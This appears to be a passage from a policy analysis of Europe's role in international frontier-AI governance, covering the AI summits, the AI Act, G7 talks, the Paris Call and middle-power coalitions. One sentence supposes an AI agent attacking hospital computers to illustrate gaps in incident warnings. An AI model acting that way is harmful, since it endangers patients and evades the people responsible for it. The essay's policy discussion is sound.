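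The EU has influence over frontier AI companies that want to sell models in its market. Its ability to act is weaker because the AI Office's safety unit is small, and it has the least opportunity to act where the United States and China treat AI as a matter of national security.

Research on the AI summits is mostly expert commentary. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh compared the 2025 Paris summit with the three original aims of the series. He identified these as establishing the science of frontier risk, giving companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and building international cooperation.

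The first aim has gone best, because the scientific report survived and the UN now has its own panel. The second aim suffered in Paris, where participating organisations hastily arranged presentations in hotels away from the summit to cover security threats and company frameworks. On the third aim, Brookings considered the testing institutes the most concrete result by late 2024.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also cited a report in The Times that the United States did not want the Paris statement to mention existential risk, the environment or the UN, and Torchio listed the same three objections. The final statement cites UN resolutions and calls for sustainable AI but does not mention existential risk. France therefore appears to have met one of the three American demands, but the United States still did not sign. The concession may have been small, since the opening speaker had told delegates that existential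 risk was science fiction.

His forecasts have had mixed results. He thought a serious security incident could bring attention back to AI risks, and the attack on Hugging Face did so in 2026. He also thought Washington would more readily accept cooperation focused narrowly on the security of advanced models. The US-China channel for AI incidents fits that view. But the United States signed the broad New Delhi Declaration and not the much narrower Paris Call, so subject matter was not its only concern.

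No study of this kind can show what would have happened without the summits. Britain might have created its testing institute anyway, and companies had begun to publish safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit.

### Europe as the main rule-maker

European Council President António Costa argued after the Dublin meeting that experience with the AI Act allows the EU to help shape international standards. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that he named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places to do this. Torchio argued in 2025 that Europe's international influence depends on standing by its rules when American politicians attack them.

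This view has factual support. The EU has binding duties for frontier models while most governments rely on promises, and much of the Paris Call resembles the Act. Companies also have a commercial reason to comply. Witnesses from Research Ireland, a public funding agency, told an Irish parliamentary committee that firms will follow European standards rather than keep separate products for different markets, according to Mondaq's *Oireachtas Joint Committee On Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations*.

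Meta kept a Llama model out of the EU in 2024 because of its rules. This one case does not refute the witnesses' general prediction, but it shows that the prediction does not always hold.

A second test is whether other governments use European ideas in the forums Costa mentioned. There is little evidence of this in the G7. In May 2026 it updated the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the EU had helped to develop. But Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from Évian a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process. South Korea's law is still the clearest case of another country taking a similar approach. The evidence that others follow Europe's rules is therefore much stronger for companies than for governments.

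### Europe as a marginal power

The economist Alicia García Herrero wrote in The Brussels Times that Europe has "no seat at the AI table", although it has the most complete set of rules. She argues in the article, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, that the American and Chinese governments do not want to use those rules. She expects the two powers to manage AI incidents between themselves while each leads its own group of countries, which would leave Brussels regulating products that Europe does not make.

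Lionel Laurent of Bloomberg similarly thinks that if Washington and Beijing ever agree on the pace of frontier AI development, the EU may be left to apply their rules, according to Adevărul's *Europa riscă să ajungă „aperitivul” din meniul lui Trump și Xi*.

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, as UA.News' *Dublin Declaration on sovereign AI in the EU presented* reported:

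75 ÷ 5 = 15

The United States therefore has about 15 times as much. Its government also has better access to new models. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, according to Tanner and colleagues.

At the G7 in Évian, the Europeans had to ask for access to American models that were already finished. Diplomats discussed a group of "trusted partners" that might receive them, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). AWP's *G7-Gipfel* reported that the leaders did not agree on a joint declaration about access.

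Some of the evidence that commentators cite for this view is weaker. European leaders did hold their discussions with Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton in Dublin, according to *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (AFP via Boursorama, 2026), although *The AI summit that got derailed* (Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, 2026) claimed they had to put AI aside to discuss Ukraine. A week later the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen. Politico's Jamie Dettmer saw Europe's absence as a sign of its waning influence, according to *Jamie Dettmer* (Fakti.bg), but the declaration he discussed was about the UN, nuclear risks and the International Criminal Court.

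According to Virkkunen, all the leading developers answered the AI Office's first questions, which counts against the view that Europe is so marginal that they can ignore its authorities. But answering questions is a small concession. No European authority is known to have made a developer delay or change a frontier model, which would be much better evidence of influence. Europe is still largely marginal in its dealings with the American and Chinese governments.

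### European governments as coalition organisers

Other Europeans hope to gain influence by working with middle powers. When Jonas Gahr Støre sought support for his appeal in September, Mark Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada would join. Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI rules with Macron on the French islands of Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, near Newfoundland. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες* gives these details in its summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

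In June, after the Évian summit, Macron said that some democracies would start building a platform within months to set common standards, including for cybersecurity, AWP reported. The Paris Call looks like a result of that plan.

Some supporters want these countries to build models as well as write rules. In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio and institutes in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden proposed that medium-sized economies pool their computing power, data and skilled people. They warned that countries would otherwise have to choose "between dependence and weakness" (quoted in Paris Peace Forum, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI*, 2025).

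Small and medium-sized countries acting together won the support of 20 countries for a possible international institution, then obtained written promises from OpenAI and Anthropic. They could also continue without waiting for the United States, where Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

A working coalition should keep most of its members from one step to the next. So far this one has not. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway supported both the September appeal and the Paris Call, as far as the shorter list of signatories shows:

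20 − 5 = 15

The other 15 countries from September, including Germany, Ireland and Spain, did not sign in November. This is an early warning, but it doesn't prove failure, because some may not have received an invitation and the Call is still open.

Leadership is uncertain too. Karadeglija reports that when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to Canadian legislation. Laurent also considers partnerships between medium-sized powers inherently unstable. According to Reporter.gr, many analysts doubt that any global standards body could achieve much without the United States and China. The coalition's best answer is that it can influence companies directly, which it will have to show by checking whether they keep their November promises.

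### Regulation as a cause of lost influence

JD Vance made the best-known version of this argument in Paris in 2025, when he called European rules "overly precautionary", as quoted in Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*.

The argument's causal steps are plausible. Legal costs hurt young companies most, so fewer of them grow large enough to train frontier models. Europe then depends on foreign developers and has less to offer in negotiations. Its rules also annoy the American government, which can restrict access to the best models. The study of websites after the EU's data protection law supports the first step, because Google lost less ground than its smaller competitors.

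The United Kingdom's record suggests that regulation is not the main cause of Europe's weakness. Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet it has not done clearly better. It tested the preview of Claude Mythos months before any EU body tested a Mythos model, but the Trump administration later blocked the British institute's early access to American models until October 2026. Britain and the EU together produced only two prominent models in 2025, and Britain was also absent from the US-China talks.

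American decisions about other partners also count against the argument. Washington's June restrictions on Anthropic's models applied to foreign nationals in general, including people from Japan, whose AI law has no fines. That same month, the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led group for chip and mineral supplies, which Tanner and colleagues put at 24 members. The AI Act was still in force. European regulation irritates Washington, but it evidently does not determine who gets access to the models or who may join the group.

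European leaders and companies often emphasise obstacles other than regulation. Mensch told the leaders in Dublin that Europe already had the technology and talent but needed speed, funding and close coordination, according to AFP. He did not list deregulation, although his company had lobbied against strict rules in 2023. According to a paper prepared for the same meeting and reported on by InfoCom, investors from outside the EU often step in when Europeans cannot finance large, risky projects. Regulation may well make Europe's problem worse, but the evidence does not support treating it as the main cause.

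### When member states act on their own

Europe's difficulty may come partly from how it organises itself. Macron arranged the Paris Call with no visible role for the EU, and Finland launched its appeal with Norway, which is not an EU member.

Critics of such initiatives have reason to worry about fragmentation. A developer that faces 27 governments and the Commission can deal with whoever asks for least. Separate promises could also leave gaps in protection. If an AI agent started attacking hospital computers, its developer might warn France, Finland and the Netherlands early under the Paris Call, while Germany and Poland would have to wait for someone to pass the warning on. A common EU position would carry more weight in Washington than three national ones.

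Supporters can reply that 27 governments take time to agree and that some opportunities pass before they do. The leaders in Dublin postponed their next discussion of AI to February 2027. National governments also control intelligence services and have seats in the UN, where the EU cannot vote. Finland's cooperation with Norway helped bring in governments including those of Kenya and Singapore, which might have been less willing to join an initiative that looked like an export of EU law.

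Macron's December meeting is a better model than his November one. He organised it with the Dutch Prime Minister, Rob Jetten, and the Finnish President and Croatian Prime Minister also attended. Eight large European companies agreed on joint projects, including new computing capacity planned by Mistral AI and the chip-machine maker ASML. Von der Leyen took part, and the Commission is preparing a fund that could buy stakes in AI companies, according to HotNews.ro. Two governments could move quickly, and the Commission could link their work to EU-wide funding and rules.

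The same approach could work for safety. Before the Dublin meeting, Estonia and Finland asked for a common EU system to respond to serious AI incidents, AFP reported. Finland had signed the Paris Call only days earlier, so it evidently saw no contradiction between acting with a small group and wanting a common European response. If the EU sets up such a system and connects it to the warnings promised in Paris, the small group's action will have extended Europe's reach. But the other 24 member states will be less well protected than the three signatories if those three keep the warnings to themselves.
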